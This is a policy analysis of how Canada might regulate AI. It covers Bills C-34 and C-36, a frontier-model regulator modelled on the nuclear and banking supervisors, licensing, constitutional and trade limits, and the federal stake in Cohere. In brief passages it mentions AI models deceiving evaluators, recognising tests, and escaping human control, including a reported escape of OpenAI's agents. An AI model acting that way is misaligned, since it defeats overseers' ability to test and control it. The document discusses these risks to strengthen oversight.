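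The AI Governance Tracker's *Bill C-36* (2026) reports that the Canadian Civil Liberties Association criticised the bill for broad exceptions and for doing too little about known harms from AI. But some exceptions are useful for safety, such as those that let a business disclose information without consent in an emergency or to report a breach of the law on its own initiative. C-36 probably wouldn't prevent a company from warning the police about a user.

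### One commission from two bills

Together, the two bills would create one regulator. C-34 would set up the Digital Safety Commission of Canada. C-36 would then amend the Acts that C-34 would create, rename the body the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission of Canada, and give it the Privacy Commissioner's powers over business. The Privacy Commissioner would remain responsible for how the federal government handles personal information. Inside the new body, a commissioner for privacy and consumer data would investigate complaints.

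C-36 therefore depends on C-34. If MPs passed only C-34, Canada would have a digital safety regulator, and the Privacy Commissioner would continue to police businesses. If C-34 failed, C-36 would have no commission to expand. MPs would have to rewrite C-36, and its privacy reforms could fail too.

Officials defended the merger by pointing to the overlap between privacy and technology rules. Their example, reported in Unpublished's *Carney government hands new privacy provisions to yet-to-be-established digital regulator*, was children's data, which involves both privacy rights and platform design. Chatbots are arguably an even better example, since a company's decision to report a user involves both safety and privacy.

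Geist calls the new body a "super-regulator" and objects that it would strip the Privacy Commissioner of authority over the private sector. The ChatGPT investigation strengthens his objection, because it made the Privacy Commissioner's office one of the few federal bodies that know how to investigate an AI company. The government could limit the loss of expertise by moving the investigators and their files to the new commission.

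### When the duties would start

Officials have allowed about a year for Parliament to pass C-34 and, according to CJME, expect to need about another 18 months to set up the regulator. Counting from June 2026, the commission would be ready around the end of 2028. The Conservative MP Jacob Mantle told the House that, by the government's estimates, it could take 12 to 18 months or more before the commission had members and could issue rules or guidance. The changes are likely several years away even if Parliament acts quickly, according to Legal 500's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)*.

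Much of the delay comes from how much the bill leaves to regulations. Mondaq's *Bill C-34* counts more than 30 powers to make them, and the commission must publish each of its draft regulations for comment. Geist has criticised the government for leaving dozens of key issues open. One MP replied that settling them all would produce a 1,500-page bill, which Geist considers implausible. C-34 is still more specific about chatbots than AIDA was in 2022, because the bill itself sets out the main duties, though not how many users a chatbot needs before they apply.

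The timing could cause problems for social media, because companies might have to check the ages of millions of users before the commission can grant any exemptions. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, advised the committee to delay the age limit until the commission can assess safety plans. She also wants the bill to list what those plans must address, including addictive design and recommendation algorithms.

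The chatbot duties could start sooner than the officials' timetable suggests. Cabinet sets the user threshold and chooses when each section takes effect, and the duties on harmful content, crises and harmful behaviour do not need further regulations. The bill also lets the chairperson exercise all of the commission's powers alone until at least two other members are in office. A small team could begin with the largest chatbots while the commission was still hiring.

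If cabinet waits instead, companies might not have to report threats to police for years. If the review section takes effect at the end of 2028, for example, the minister would have until the end of 2031 to start the review, and a year after finishing it to give Parliament the report. Requiring companies to report threats would then take another bill, unless MPs amend C-34 now.

### Whether to change the Criminal Code too

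When Miller introduced C-34, British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that Canada urgently needed a national safety standard and that self-regulation was not keeping people safe. In addition to the bill, she wants changes to the Criminal Code. The federal government has replied that the Code is already "technology-neutral".

The Code forbids people to counsel or help someone else to commit murder, whatever technology they use. But a chatbot cannot commit a crime, because it is not a person. To convict the company of such an offence, prosecutors would normally have to prove that a senior officer was at fault, and an executive who never saw the conversation is unlikely to have intended a murder. "Technology-neutral" law therefore works well against a user who plans an attack with a chatbot's help, but poorly against the company that built it.

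Criminal negligence looks more promising, since it requires reckless disregard for other people's lives rather than an intention to kill. A company can be criminally negligent for failing to act only if it had a legal duty to act. Canadian law imposes no general duty to report a planned crime, and C-34's voluntary guidelines would not create one, though its compulsory duties might. If an operator knew that its chatbot was encouraging users to kill and did nothing, prosecutors could argue that it had recklessly ignored section 53.

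A new criminal offence could fill the remaining gap by punishing a company, or the executives responsible, for failing to report a serious threat they knew about. It could carry a prison sentence, which C-34 does not. But prosecutors would have to prove the offence beyond reasonable doubt, usually after somebody had died, whereas the commission could act on the balance of probabilities and before anyone was hurt. Since C-34 is already in committee and carries large fines, making reporting compulsory in that bill would be quicker than amending the Criminal Code separately.

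## What a regulator for advanced AI would need

An Act can require a developer to test its models and report the results, but someone must then judge whether the tests were adequate. Canada's nuclear and banking regulators do this kind of work in their fields, each with more than 1,000 staff. For advanced AI, Parliament could give the job to the digital safety commission that C-34 would create, to CAISI or to a new agency. All three options would cost public money and so need the government's consent. Any of these bodies would struggle to hire staff and would have to supervise Cohere, in which the federal government is buying a stake of up to $1.6 billion.

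### What an agency adds to a duty

Suppose a developer reports that its new model refused all 300 requests for help with a shooting. An inspector asks for the raw transcripts and finds 340. The developer says it left out 40 because the testing software had malfunctioned. An evaluator on the agency's staff reads those 40 and concludes that in nine cases the software worked and the model gave usable advice. The agency orders the developer to withdraw the model until it fixes the problem. A few months later, the agency makes a rule requiring developers to hand over every transcript.

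Without the inspector, nobody in government would have known about the missing 40. Police could have obtained a warrant to seize the transcripts only if they had reasonable grounds to believe that someone had committed an offence, and the developer's report gave them none. A judge would have needed rival experts to tell a software fault from a real failure. If Parliament had written the testing method into the Act, it would have had to pass another bill to close the loophole.

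The agency can also be wrong. If its evaluator misread those nine transcripts, one official's error would cost the company weeks of sales. The company needs a quick way to challenge the order, though the model should preferably stay off the market until the challenge is decided.

### Nuclear safety: permission first

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) has an arrangement like this under Canada's *Nuclear Safety and Control Act* (1997). An inspector can order a licensee to take any measure the inspector considers necessary for health, safety or national security. The licensee must comply even if it hasn't yet had a chance to give its side, but the commission must review every such order and can change or revoke it. Inspectors can also enter a nuclear facility at any reasonable time, run tests and question the staff.

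The commission's main power, licensing, applies much earlier. Nobody may prepare a site for a reactor, or build or run one, without a licence. The commission can issue a licence only if it believes the applicant is qualified and will adequately protect people, the environment and national security, so an applicant with poor evidence doesn't get one. The commission can also attach any condition it considers necessary, including a financial guarantee.

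The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *2026–27 Departmental Plan* (2026) highlights that the commission licensed the construction of a new nuclear project at Darlington, Ontario, within 24 months. It also acknowledges a risk that the commission "may not have the expertise necessary" to regulate new technologies, such as small reactors. The government gave the commission $50 million over five years to prepare for small reactors. An AI regulator would probably find it harder to keep up, because AI models change far faster than reactor designs and it would start without the commission's long experience.

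### Banks: supervision by guideline

OSFI, the banking supervisor, mostly supervises how a bank manages its models and does not approve each one. Under Guideline E-23, the bank should keep an inventory of its models, rate their risks, have someone independent of the developers review them, and monitor them in use. A bank may approve a model with known weaknesses if it has measures to compensate for them or can justify using it anyway.

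Banks have good reason to follow a guideline even though it is not a statute. The Bank Act lets the superintendent order a bank to stop an unsafe practice and, in serious cases, take control of the bank.

OSFI could write its AI rules without a bill, but the process was slow. It published the draft on 20 November 2023, according to Torys' *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23* (2025), and the final version takes effect nearly three and a half years later. Part of the delay was a concession to institutions, which had asked for three years to comply instead of the twelve months OSFI proposed, according to OSFI's covering letter. An AI regulator would need a faster procedure for emergencies, such as a temporary rule that binds companies at once and expires after six months unless the regulator has consulted on a permanent one.

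The banking approach also relies on an incentive that AI developers may lack. A bank that trusts a bad model tends to lose its own money, so it has reason to want a serious review. If a chatbot helps someone attack a power grid, most of the losses fall on people who have never dealt with the developer.

### What regulators cost

The best Canadian cost estimate for a new technology regulator comes from the Parliamentary Budget Officer (PBO), who prices proposals for MPs. The PBO's *The Online Harms Act* (2024) put the operating costs of the bodies in Bill C-63, the earlier online harms bill, at $201 million over five years. The table compares these bodies with the two existing regulators, using figures from the CNSC's plan, OSFI's *2025–26 Departmental plan at a glance* and OSFI's *Financial highlights for the period ended June 30, 2026*.

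| | Nuclear commission | OSFI | Bodies in Bill C-63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding law | Nuclear Safety and Control Act, 1997 | OSFI Act, 1987 | None, because the bill died |
| Supervises | Nearly 1,650 licensees | About 350 financial institutions and 1,200 pension plans | Social media services |
| Main method | Licences before operation | Guidelines and supervision | Duties, orders and fines |
| Staff | 1,100 (2026–27) | 1,303 (2025–26) | 330 at full capacity |
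| Planned spending | $207.3 million a year | $351.3 million a year | $201 million over five years |
| Who pays | Licence fees cover about 70% of expenses | Mainly the industry, for more than 99% of expenses | Taxpayers, less any fines or charges |

The PBO took the staff numbers from the heritage department, which had looked at other federal regulators and at agencies in Britain and Australia. It assumed that each employee would cost about as much as at other mid-sized federal agencies. That figure is reasonable for a body that handles complaints about social media, but it would probably be too low for one that tests frontier models, since the people who can do this are expensive. The PBO warned that costs could rise if the new bodies relied heavily on outside lawyers, consultants or computer specialists.

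Industry could pay much of the cost of an AI regulator. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission expects $156.5 million in licence fees against $224.1 million in expenses this year, according to its *Future-Oriented Statement of Operations for the Year Ending March 31, 2027*. Taxpayers cover most of the rest, partly because hospitals and universities are exempt from the fees.

Fees would be a less stable source of income for an AI regulator than they are for OSFI, which spreads its costs over hundreds of institutions and would lose little if one left. If six AI developers shared the bill equally and one withdrew from Canada, the regulator would lose a sixth of its income. The others could use the threat of leaving to put pressure on it. Parliament should probably guarantee a basic budget and use fees for the rest.

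### Hiring people who can test a model

In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, to lead its work on severe dangers from its models, at US$555,000 a year plus shares. Most evaluators earn much less than this senior job pays, but the gap with government pay is still wide. The nuclear commission's planned salaries and benefits average about $162,000 per employee. Even OSFI, which charges its costs to banks and insurers, lists competition for specialised talent among its risks.

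Britain has come closest to solving this problem. Its AI Security Institute began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million, chaired by the technology investor Ian Hogarth. Hogarth reported that the responsible department had only one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived. He recruited directly from companies and universities. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became a research director, and Jade Leung came from OpenAI. David Krueger, who later told Canadian MPs that tests cannot show an AI system to be safe, helped plan the early research.

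The institute has advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000 (roughly C$270,000), using a special allowance to top up civil service pay. The companies pay more, but the institute's recruits also get early access to unreleased models and a say in what the government does about them. Canada could offer the same if its regulator had a right to see those models. On pay, it could follow the Nuclear Safety and Control Act, which lets the nuclear safety commission hire specialists outside the usual public service rules and set their salaries in consultation with the Treasury Board.

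A modest AI regulator might have 40 evaluators, costing $350,000 each in pay and benefits, and 80 other staff, each costing the nuclear commission's average. Together they would cost about $27 million a year. Offices, travel and other expenses at the nuclear commission's rate would add $5 million, bringing the total to $32 million, not including computing power for the tests. If six developers split the cost, each would pay about $5.3 million. That is less than 1 per cent of revenue for a company at the US$500 million threshold in the hypothetical testing bill above.

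Many of these recruits would come from the companies they would supervise, and some would want to go back. A two-year ban on returning would reduce the temptation to go easy on a future employer, but would also deter good candidates. A ban on working on their former employer's models would deter fewer candidates and prevent the most obvious conflicts.

### Three places to put it

Extending the digital safety commission would give the regulator powers that C-34 already contains, including inspections, orders and large fines. MPs would mainly have to extend the commission's coverage to developers of frontier models and add a duty to test those models. The commission would answer to Parliament through a different minister from the one promoting the AI industry. But it would also be responsible from the start for social media, age limits and, if C-36 passes, the privacy practices of most businesses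 in Canada. Millions of people use those services and will complain about them, but they won't complain about a model that might deceive its evaluators next year, so the commission could easily neglect frontier AI. A commissioner with a separate budget for advanced AI would reduce that risk.

CAISI already works on testing and has partners abroad, so one option is to give it legal powers. That would take time, because CAISI is an office inside the industry department and Parliament would first have to establish it in law. If it stayed in the department, it would have the same problem as AIDA's commissioner, who would have worked for a minister responsible for helping the industry grow. Companies might also tell CAISI less once it could fine them. Britain has so far kept its institute out of enforcement.

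Canada separates investigation from enforcement in transport. The Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and publishes its findings but cannot punish anyone, and Transport Canada enforces the rules. The Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) could likewise run tests and publish the results, while a regulator compelled developers to cooperate and acted on those results.

A new agency could have a clear mandate and a law that fits it, and would most resemble the independent authority that the Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology recommended. It would also take the longest to set up. Both of Canada's model regulators grew out of existing bodies. OSFI merged two federal offices after two Alberta banks failed in 1985. The nuclear commission replaced a board that dated from 1946, and even so, its Act came into force only in 2000, three years after royal assent.

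The most practical arrangement is probably a separate AI branch in the digital safety commission, with CAISI as its laboratory. This would require C-34 to pass. MPs have already settled that bill's scope, so the heritage committee may be unable to add frontier models to it, and covering them would likely take a second bill.

### Independence and the Cohere stake

Canada has already had a dispute in which the government owned the company that its regulator was supervising. In November 2007, a reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, that made a large share of the world's medical isotopes stopped for maintenance. Its operator, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, was a federal Crown corporation. The nuclear commission would not let the operator restart the reactor because it had not connected two cooling pumps to an emergency power supply, as the licence required.

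Hospitals ran short of isotopes, and in December Parliament passed an emergency law allowing the reactor to run. Ministers had a serious argument for the law, since patients were waiting for scans. But in January 2008 cabinet removed Linda Keen as the commission's president, the night before she was due to testify to a committee of MPs. Gary Lunn was the minister responsible for both the Crown corporation and the commission. The Act allowed cabinet to remove a commission member only for cause, and the Federal Court held in 2009 that this protected Keen's seat but not her position as president. A law creating an AI regulator should protect both the president's seat and the presidency itself.

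Ottawa's planned stake in Cohere creates a similar conflict. Mark Carney announced it on 29 October 2026 as part of a financing round that would value the company at nearly $36 billion, according to BetaKit's *Feds to buy stake in Cohere via planned $7-billion Series E*. If Ottawa invests the full amount at that price, it will own about 4.4 per cent of the company. It had already promised up to $240 million towards Cohere's computing capacity, an investment it completed in March 2025 (Government of Canada, 2025). It has also agreed to explore using Cohere's AI across federal departments.

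If a regulator delayed a Cohere model and the company's value fell by 10 per cent, the public would lose $160 million on paper. An order against OpenAI might send customers to Cohere, and OpenAI's lawyers would raise this in court even if the order was fair.

Evan Solomon, the AI minister, told BetaKit that the investment was meant to keep Cohere and its intellectual property in Canada, let Canadians share in its profits and secure "a seat at the table". He had earlier described this as a seat "to control and build this technology", according to BetaKit's *Cohere deal won't be last time feds take stake in Canadian tech*. Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere* reported that Cohere's promises in return included continuing to work with CAISI. A shareholder with influence might make a company more careful, but the government's stake would give it no influence over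 Cohere's American competitors.

The government has not published the commercial terms. Solomon told BetaKit that they were commercially sensitive and that disclosing them would weaken Canada's position in negotiating other investments. That is a fair reason to keep the price of later instalments private, but not to hide whether Canada can appoint a director or veto decisions, which anyone judging the conflict would need to know.

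Officials can also have conflicts of interest. Patrick Pichette, a former Cohere director who now runs Shared Services Canada, the federal technology agency, told MPs that he still owned shares in Cohere. He denied any conflict and said he was setting up a blind trust on the ethics commissioner's instructions, according to Western Standard's *Federal tech chief denies conflict over stake in firm pledged $1.6 billion*. A regulator could forbid its staff to own shares in AI developers.

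A regulator can supervise a company independently even when the government owns it. OSFI, for example, supervises the Canada Mortgage and Housing Corporation, which the federal government wholly owns. Under the nuclear Act, Cabinet can give the commission binding instructions on broad policy, but it must publish them and table them in Parliament. An AI law could copy that rule and forbid instructions about a particular company. The minister in charge of the regulator should also have no role in managing the Cohere shares.

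### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator ends up serving the companies it supervises. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, raised this risk in September after Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the US government to loosen antitrust rules so that AI companies could cooperate on safety. Gomez said that a few Silicon Valley companies should not set the standard and "pull up the ladder behind them", CityNews reported. France's finance minister, Roland Lescure, similarly complained that slowing everyone down would keep the leading companies ahead.

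In *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*, Karadeglia and Lord (2026) report that Gomez, Cohere's CEO, objected to companies regulating themselves. He said the risks were real and that solutions should come from the public and government, in consultation with industry. Taken at his word, he is in effect arguing for a public regulator.

Gomez's worry still applies to a regulator, because large companies can afford rules that would ruin a small competitor. OpenAI could easily pay a $5 million annual fee that could bankrupt a startup. The usual answer is to exempt small companies, as the American laws do with revenue thresholds. Rules aimed only at the most capable models would mostly bind the companies that Gomez accuses of wanting them. A danger can also be real even if the person warning about it would profit from regulation.

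Companies can also capture a regulator simply because it hears from no one else. The nuclear commission holds public hearings on licences and runs a fund that helps Indigenous nations and members of the public take part. An AI regulator could similarly pay independent researchers to challenge a developer's evidence.

A Canadian AI regulator seems at least as likely to be captured by Cohere as by Silicon Valley. BetaKit's *Finance Minister calls Cohere the “poster child” for government investment* describes François-Philippe Champagne's hope of building global champions with public money. A regulator that fined Cohere would be unpopular with the ministers who decide the regulator's budget.

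### What a licence would require

Under a licensing law, a developer could not go ahead until the regulator said yes. Following the nuclear example, a law could require permission at three stages:

1. **Before training a model above a set size.** The developer shows that it can protect the model from theft, contain it and shut it down.
2. **Before using the model inside the company.** The developer shows that it has tested for attempts to escape human control and that staff can monitor what the model does.
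3. **Before release.** An outside evaluator confirms that the safeguards work, and the developer has a plan for incidents and money set aside for damage.

The regulator could attach conditions to a licence and suspend it if the developer broke them or new evidence appeared. Licensing would cover dangers that arise before a model goes on sale, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July. But the first two stages would apply only to developers working in Canada. For now that mainly means Cohere, which would face the strictest rules in the country while its larger rivals trained their models elsewhere.

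Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a licensing agency to the US Senate in May 2023, and Congress did not create one. The European Union does not require approval before a company releases a general-purpose model. China comes closest to licensing, since companies must register many generative AI services and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public. Much of that assessment concerns politically sensitive content.

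One reason for the reluctance is that a regulator would need a standard for approving models. Nuclear engineers can estimate how often a reactor design would suffer serious damage, but nobody can estimate how often a model would lose its safeguards or escape control. Without such estimates, the regulator would have to refuse almost every model or approve models largely on trust. If an approved model then hurt people, the company would cite its licence in its defence.

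The nuclear commission took 24 months over Darlington, which was fast for a reactor that may run for 60 years. An AI model that waited that long would be obsolete before anyone in Canada could use it. Governments also fear that developers will go elsewhere. The objection that regulation protects established companies from new competitors is strongest for licensing, because a newcomer could not earn anything until officials had finished with its application.

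One possible compromise is modelled on Canada's rules for new chemicals. A developer would notify the regulator and could release its model after, say, 45 days unless the regulator objected. The developer would need a licence only if its own tests or an outside evaluator had found a serious danger, such as the ability to guide an amateur through making a virus. Most models would reach Canadians a few weeks late, and the regulator's 40 evaluators could spend their time on the few that had failed a test.

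## Limits set by the Constitution, trade agreements and distance

Parliament can probably require AI developers to test their models if it chooses the right form of law. A ban on selling untested models fits the federal power over criminal law, while a permanent regulator fits the federal power over trade. The United States could object to either approach, and a foreign company could ignore the law or withdraw its products from Canada.

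The Constitution Act, 1867 gives the provinces control over "property and civil rights", which includes most contracts and most regulation of business. A federal AI law must therefore fall under a specific federal power. If a province or a company challenges the law, judges first decide the law's main subject (its "pith and substance") and then which level of government has power over it.

### Criminal law

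The criminal law power extends well beyond the Criminal Code. It has supported laws on subjects including tobacco advertising, the environment and excessive interest rates (Torys, 2020). A law qualifies if it contains a prohibition, attaches a penalty and has a criminal law purpose, such as protecting health or security.

The Supreme Court applied this test in 2020 to the Genetic Non-Discrimination Act, which MPs had passed against the cabinet's wishes. Quebec's government had referred the Act to the province's Court of Appeal, which found it unconstitutional. The federal government sided with Quebec at the Supreme Court, so a coalition of patient groups had to defend the Act. The Court upheld the Act by five judges to four.

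In *Reference re Genetic Non-Discrimination Act* (2020), three of the five majority judges of the Supreme Court of Canada held that Parliament needs only a "reasoned apprehension of harm" to a public interest and does not have to prove a degree of seriousness, according to the headnote. That would help an AI law, because nobody can prove how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI. But the other two majority judges wrote separately and treated the Act as a health measure, according to the Court's plain-language summary. The four dissenters thought the Act regulated contracts, which is a provincial matter.

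A testing duty would best fit Parliament's criminal law power if it were written as a ban on offering a frontier model in Canada without first testing it for listed dangers. The sponsor of a private member's bill would probably have to rely on criminal law anyway, since the bill could not create an agency without the government's consent.

The federal criminal law power can support a fairly elaborate regulatory scheme. In 1997 the Supreme Court upheld federal controls on toxic substances by five to four, even though ministers assessed each substance before restricting it. But in 2010 it struck down much of an Act on assisted reproduction because those parts regulated ordinary medical practice. An AI Act with detailed rules for everyday uses would be at greater risk of being struck down for similar reasons.

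### General trade and commerce

Parliament can also regulate trade that affects the country as a whole. The leading case, *General Motors v. City National Leasing*, began with a complaint about car loans. City National alleged that General Motors had supported low-interest loans for its competitors, according to Quimbee's *General Motors of Canada Ltd. v. City National Leasing*, and sued under the federal competition statute. In 1989 the Supreme Court upheld the right to sue because it was part of a valid national scheme. Chief Justice Brian Dickson set out five questions for such cases:

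1. Is the law part of a general regulatory scheme?
2. Does an agency continuously oversee the scheme?
3. Does the scheme concern trade as a whole, and not just one industry?
4. Would the provinces, even acting together, lack the constitutional power to create it?
5. Would it fail if one or more provinces stayed out?

Judges weigh the answers together, so a law can be upheld even if one answer is "no". The second question favours laws that a regulator enforces. *General Regulation of Trade Affecting the Whole Dominion* quotes Chief Justice Bora Laskin's objection, in an earlier case, to federal legislation whose enforcement was "left to the chance of private redress". An AI Act enforced only through victims' lawsuits would therefore be weaker under the trade power than one enforced by a commission.

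The third question is harder for AI. In 2011 the Court rejected a proposed national securities regulator, largely because it would have taken over the day-to-day supervision of an industry from the provinces. Ottawa would have to argue that frontier AI is different because banks, hospitals and shops all depend on the same few models. PIPEDA is an encouraging precedent. It covers businesses in many industries and rests partly on the trade power, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026).

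### National concern

Parliament may also make laws for the "peace, order, and good government" of Canada, which lets it deal with matters of national concern. Canadian Lawyer's *Majority finds matter is of national concern* reported that the Supreme Court upheld the federal carbon price on this basis in 2021, by six to three. To rely on this power, the federal government must first produce evidence that the matter is important enough to the whole country. The matter must then be "single, distinct and indivisible", which includes showing that the provinces could not handle it on their own. Finally, the harm from leaving Parliament without the power must outweigh the intrusion on provincial autonomy, which Blakes calls a new proportionality test.

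The judges upheld the federal carbon price partly because they defined the matter narrowly. According to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Yes, the Federal Government Can Put a Price on Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2021), they recognised federal power over minimum national standards for carbon pricing stringency, but not over climate change as a whole. Catastrophic danger from frontier models could be a similarly narrow matter. If one province tolerated a model that helped someone make a virus, the virus could spread to every other province. "Artificial intelligence" as a whole would almost certainly be too broad.

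According to Torys' *Supreme Court upholds Greenhouse Gas Pollution Pricing Act* (2021), courts have used the national concern doctrine only in "exceptional" cases because the doctrine could easily upset the balance between Parliament and the provinces. Government lawyers defending an AI regulator would do better to rely mainly on the trade power and use national concern as a backup argument.

### How a federal law can overreach

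In October 2023 the Supreme Court ruled, by five to two, that the main part of the federal Impact Assessment Act was unconstitutional. The Act let federal officials review large projects such as mines and dams, and ministers then decided whether the harmful effects were in the public interest. The majority accepted that Ottawa could protect federal interests such as fisheries, but found that the Act defined federal effects too broadly and let ministers block a project for reasons that had little to do with those effects. Parliament narrowed the Act in 2024.

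An AI Act could repeat this mistake by letting a minister refuse any model "in the public interest". AIDA's list of high-impact uses included hiring and health care, which the provinces mostly regulate, so a federal licence that depended on those uses would invite a constitutional challenge. It would be safer for the Act to name the dangers and limit officials' powers to them.

### The Charter

A law within federal power must still respect the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Section 2(b) protects expression, and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada accepts that ChatGPT's prompts and answers may count as expression. A duty to test a model restricts almost nobody's speech, but a duty to publish failure rates compels a company to speak. Governments can justify reasonable limits on expression, and in 2007 the Supreme Court upheld a requirement that health warnings cover half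 of a cigarette package. Rules about what a chatbot may say, like those in Bill C-34, are more vulnerable to a Charter challenge.

Section 8 of the Charter forbids unreasonable searches. Courts give compliance inspectors more freedom than police, but officials who are mainly building a prosecution normally need a warrant. Compulsory reports to the police raise a harder question, because a company that scans private chats on the government's orders may in effect be conducting a search on the state's behalf. A duty to report only conversations that employees have already reviewed would be easier to defend.

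### Source code and the trade agreement

The *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, reproduced by Global Affairs Canada, has a chapter on digital trade. Under Article 19.16, a government may not demand the source code of software owned by a company from another member country, or an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of selling or using the software. A regulator may still require the code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, if it protects the code from unauthorised disclosure.

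| Canadian demand on an American developer | Likely position under CUSMA |
|---|---|
| Test the model and submit the results | Allowed, because the results are not source code |
| Let an outside evaluator question the model | Probably allowed, for the same reason |
| Submit the source code before any sale | Prohibited |
| Give a regulator the source code after an incident | Allowed, with safeguards |
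| Let a private auditor read the source code before any sale | Prohibited, because the exception covers only regulators and courts |
| Keep the model on servers in Canada | Prohibited as a condition of doing business |

A witness told MPs that the source-code rule makes access "difficult or potentially impossible", though nobody had yet tested the rule, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the rule could impede AI regulation. This fear seems exaggerated for a testing duty, because evaluators usually learn more about a model's dangers by prompting it than by reading its code.

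Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, are a bigger uncertainty. Evaluators may need them to check inside a model for signs that it has recognised a test. The digital chapter doesn't mention weights, but a developer could argue that they express an algorithm, which the chapter defines as "a defined sequence of steps", even though programmers don't write them as code. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker* lists a side letter on source code and model weights among the possible changes to the agreement.

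The chapter also forbids treating digital products from another member country worse than similar domestic ones. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations and US$500 million in revenue might cover several American companies and no Canadian ones, and the US government could call that disguised discrimination. Canada's best reply would be that California and New York use the same thresholds. It could also invoke CUSMA's exceptions for protecting human life and for essential security.

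CUSMA's future is uncertain. At the joint review on 1 July 2026, Canada and Mexico wanted to extend it for 16 years, but the United States refused to renew it "in its current form". The agreement remains in force until July 2036, with annual reviews, according to Mondaq's *CUSMA Still In Force Notwithstanding US Decision To Not Renew* (2026). Any member can leave sooner on six months' notice. Legal 500's *The USMCA After July 1, 2026, Review* (2026) warns that the United States could use the annual reviews to demand concessions on digital trade.

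### American pressure

Canada has already given up one digital measure under US trade pressure. Its digital services tax would have taken 3 per cent of certain revenue that large technology companies earned from Canadian users. In June 2025 Donald Trump suspended trade talks over the tax, and Mark Carney dropped it hours before the first payments were due.

The concession gained Canada little. The United States froze the talks again that October, this time over an Ontario advertisement criticising tariffs. In July 2026 the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that countries "don't really get credit for doing something bad and then undoing it", according to CityNews' *Canada's concessions have meant little to Trump administration* (2026).

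In August, Canada and the United States came close to a deal that included "digital trade alignment". Geist (2026), in *Digital Trade Alignment*, thought this might cover the abandoned tax, payments for news links and limits on storing data in Canada. He thought the age checks in Bill C-34 were unlikely to be included. The talks collapsed on 21 August, and 50 per cent tariffs took effect on billions of dollars' worth of Canadian goods. Digital policy does not appear to have been a major obstacle (Geist, 2026, *Culture Off the Table*). In mid-November Canada's trade minister, Dominic LeBlanc, told MPs that a deal was still possible, while Trump was threatening higher duties from January (Head Topics, *LeBlanc updates advisory committee on Canada-U.S. trade talks after midterm elections*).

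A Canadian AI bill could easily become part of this dispute. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which represents Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, strongly opposed Bill C-27 and asked the US trade representative for a "firm response", according to The Wire Report (2025). A testing duty would give Washington less to complain about than the tax did, since it would not transfer the companies' revenue to Ottawa. The main American developers have also agreed to outside audits at home. But Trump has attacked state AI laws by executive order, so the existence of similar rules in California may not sway him.

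### Reaching a company in California

OpenAI argued that Canada's privacy commissioners had no authority over anything it did before releasing ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, because until then it had no office or employees in Canada. The four commissioners who investigated ChatGPT rejected this argument. The federal privacy law applies to a foreign company that has a "real and substantial connection" to Canada, even if the company has no physical presence there.

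The commissioners had plenty of evidence of a connection to Canada after ChatGPT's release. By January 2024, ChatGPT had several million monthly users in Canada, including several hundred thousand paying subscribers, and OpenAI's terms of service applied to them. For the period before the release, the commissioners relied on training data that included Canadians' personal information. OpenAI had used this information to develop ChatGPT and still held it, and they considered that development "inextricably connected" to the later commercial service.

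A testing duty also concerns work a company does before release, so this reasoning could help defend one. Parliament could strengthen the connection to Canada by limiting the duty to models offered here. A model that never left a Californian laboratory would have a much weaker connection, even if its training data included Canadians' posts. Courts have been fairly receptive to these arguments. In 2025 an Ontario judge accepted jurisdiction over news publishers' copyright claims against OpenAI. In 2026 British Columbia's Court of Appeal confirmed the provincial commissioner's authority over Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, which has sought leave to appeal to the Supreme Court.

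OpenAI cooperated despite its objections. Its employees gave interviews in San Francisco, online and in Gatineau, Quebec, and the investigators spent six months testing ChatGPT in the federal office's laboratory. Besides the failures over consent, the commissioners found that OpenAI had not warned users clearly enough about inaccurate answers or given everyone an effective way to correct or delete their information.

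OpenAI maintained that it had complied with the law in most respects, but it still made changes. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI’s ChatGPT* lists new rules for deleting data and a tool that blocks specific personal details about public figures. The company also promised to test, by 6 November 2026, whether its models refuse to give the names and birth dates of public figures' underage relatives. This is a small testing duty that OpenAI accepted voluntarily. The commissioners of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta still consider the consent problem unresolved.

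A less cooperative company would be harder to control. A Canadian court could fine it and seize its Canadian assets, but foreign courts generally refuse to collect another country's fines. Other court orders can also be unenforceable abroad. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order that Google remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide, but a federal judge in California then blocked enforcement of the order in the United States. Canada's strongest sanction would be to shut a company out of the Canadian market, though the company might leave before that happened.

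### Whether companies would leave

Meta's response to the Online News Act is the clearest warning that a foreign company may withdraw a service from Canada to avoid regulation. The 2023 Act required Meta and Google to compensate publishers for news on their platforms. Google agreed to pay $100 million a year in return for an exemption, but Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada, and the block is still in place.

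A year after Meta blocked news in Canada, the country's news outlets had lost 85 per cent of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram, and 212 local outlets had become inactive on social media, according to the Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Old News, New Reality*. Meta was "seemingly unaffected", according to a report on CJME. It may eventually get an exemption on better terms than Google's. *Miller declines comment on reported Meta deal to restore news content* (Karadeglija, 2026) describes a reported proposal for Meta to restore news, seek commercial deals with publishers and fund two journalism positions. The proposal was part of the trade talks that collapsed in August.

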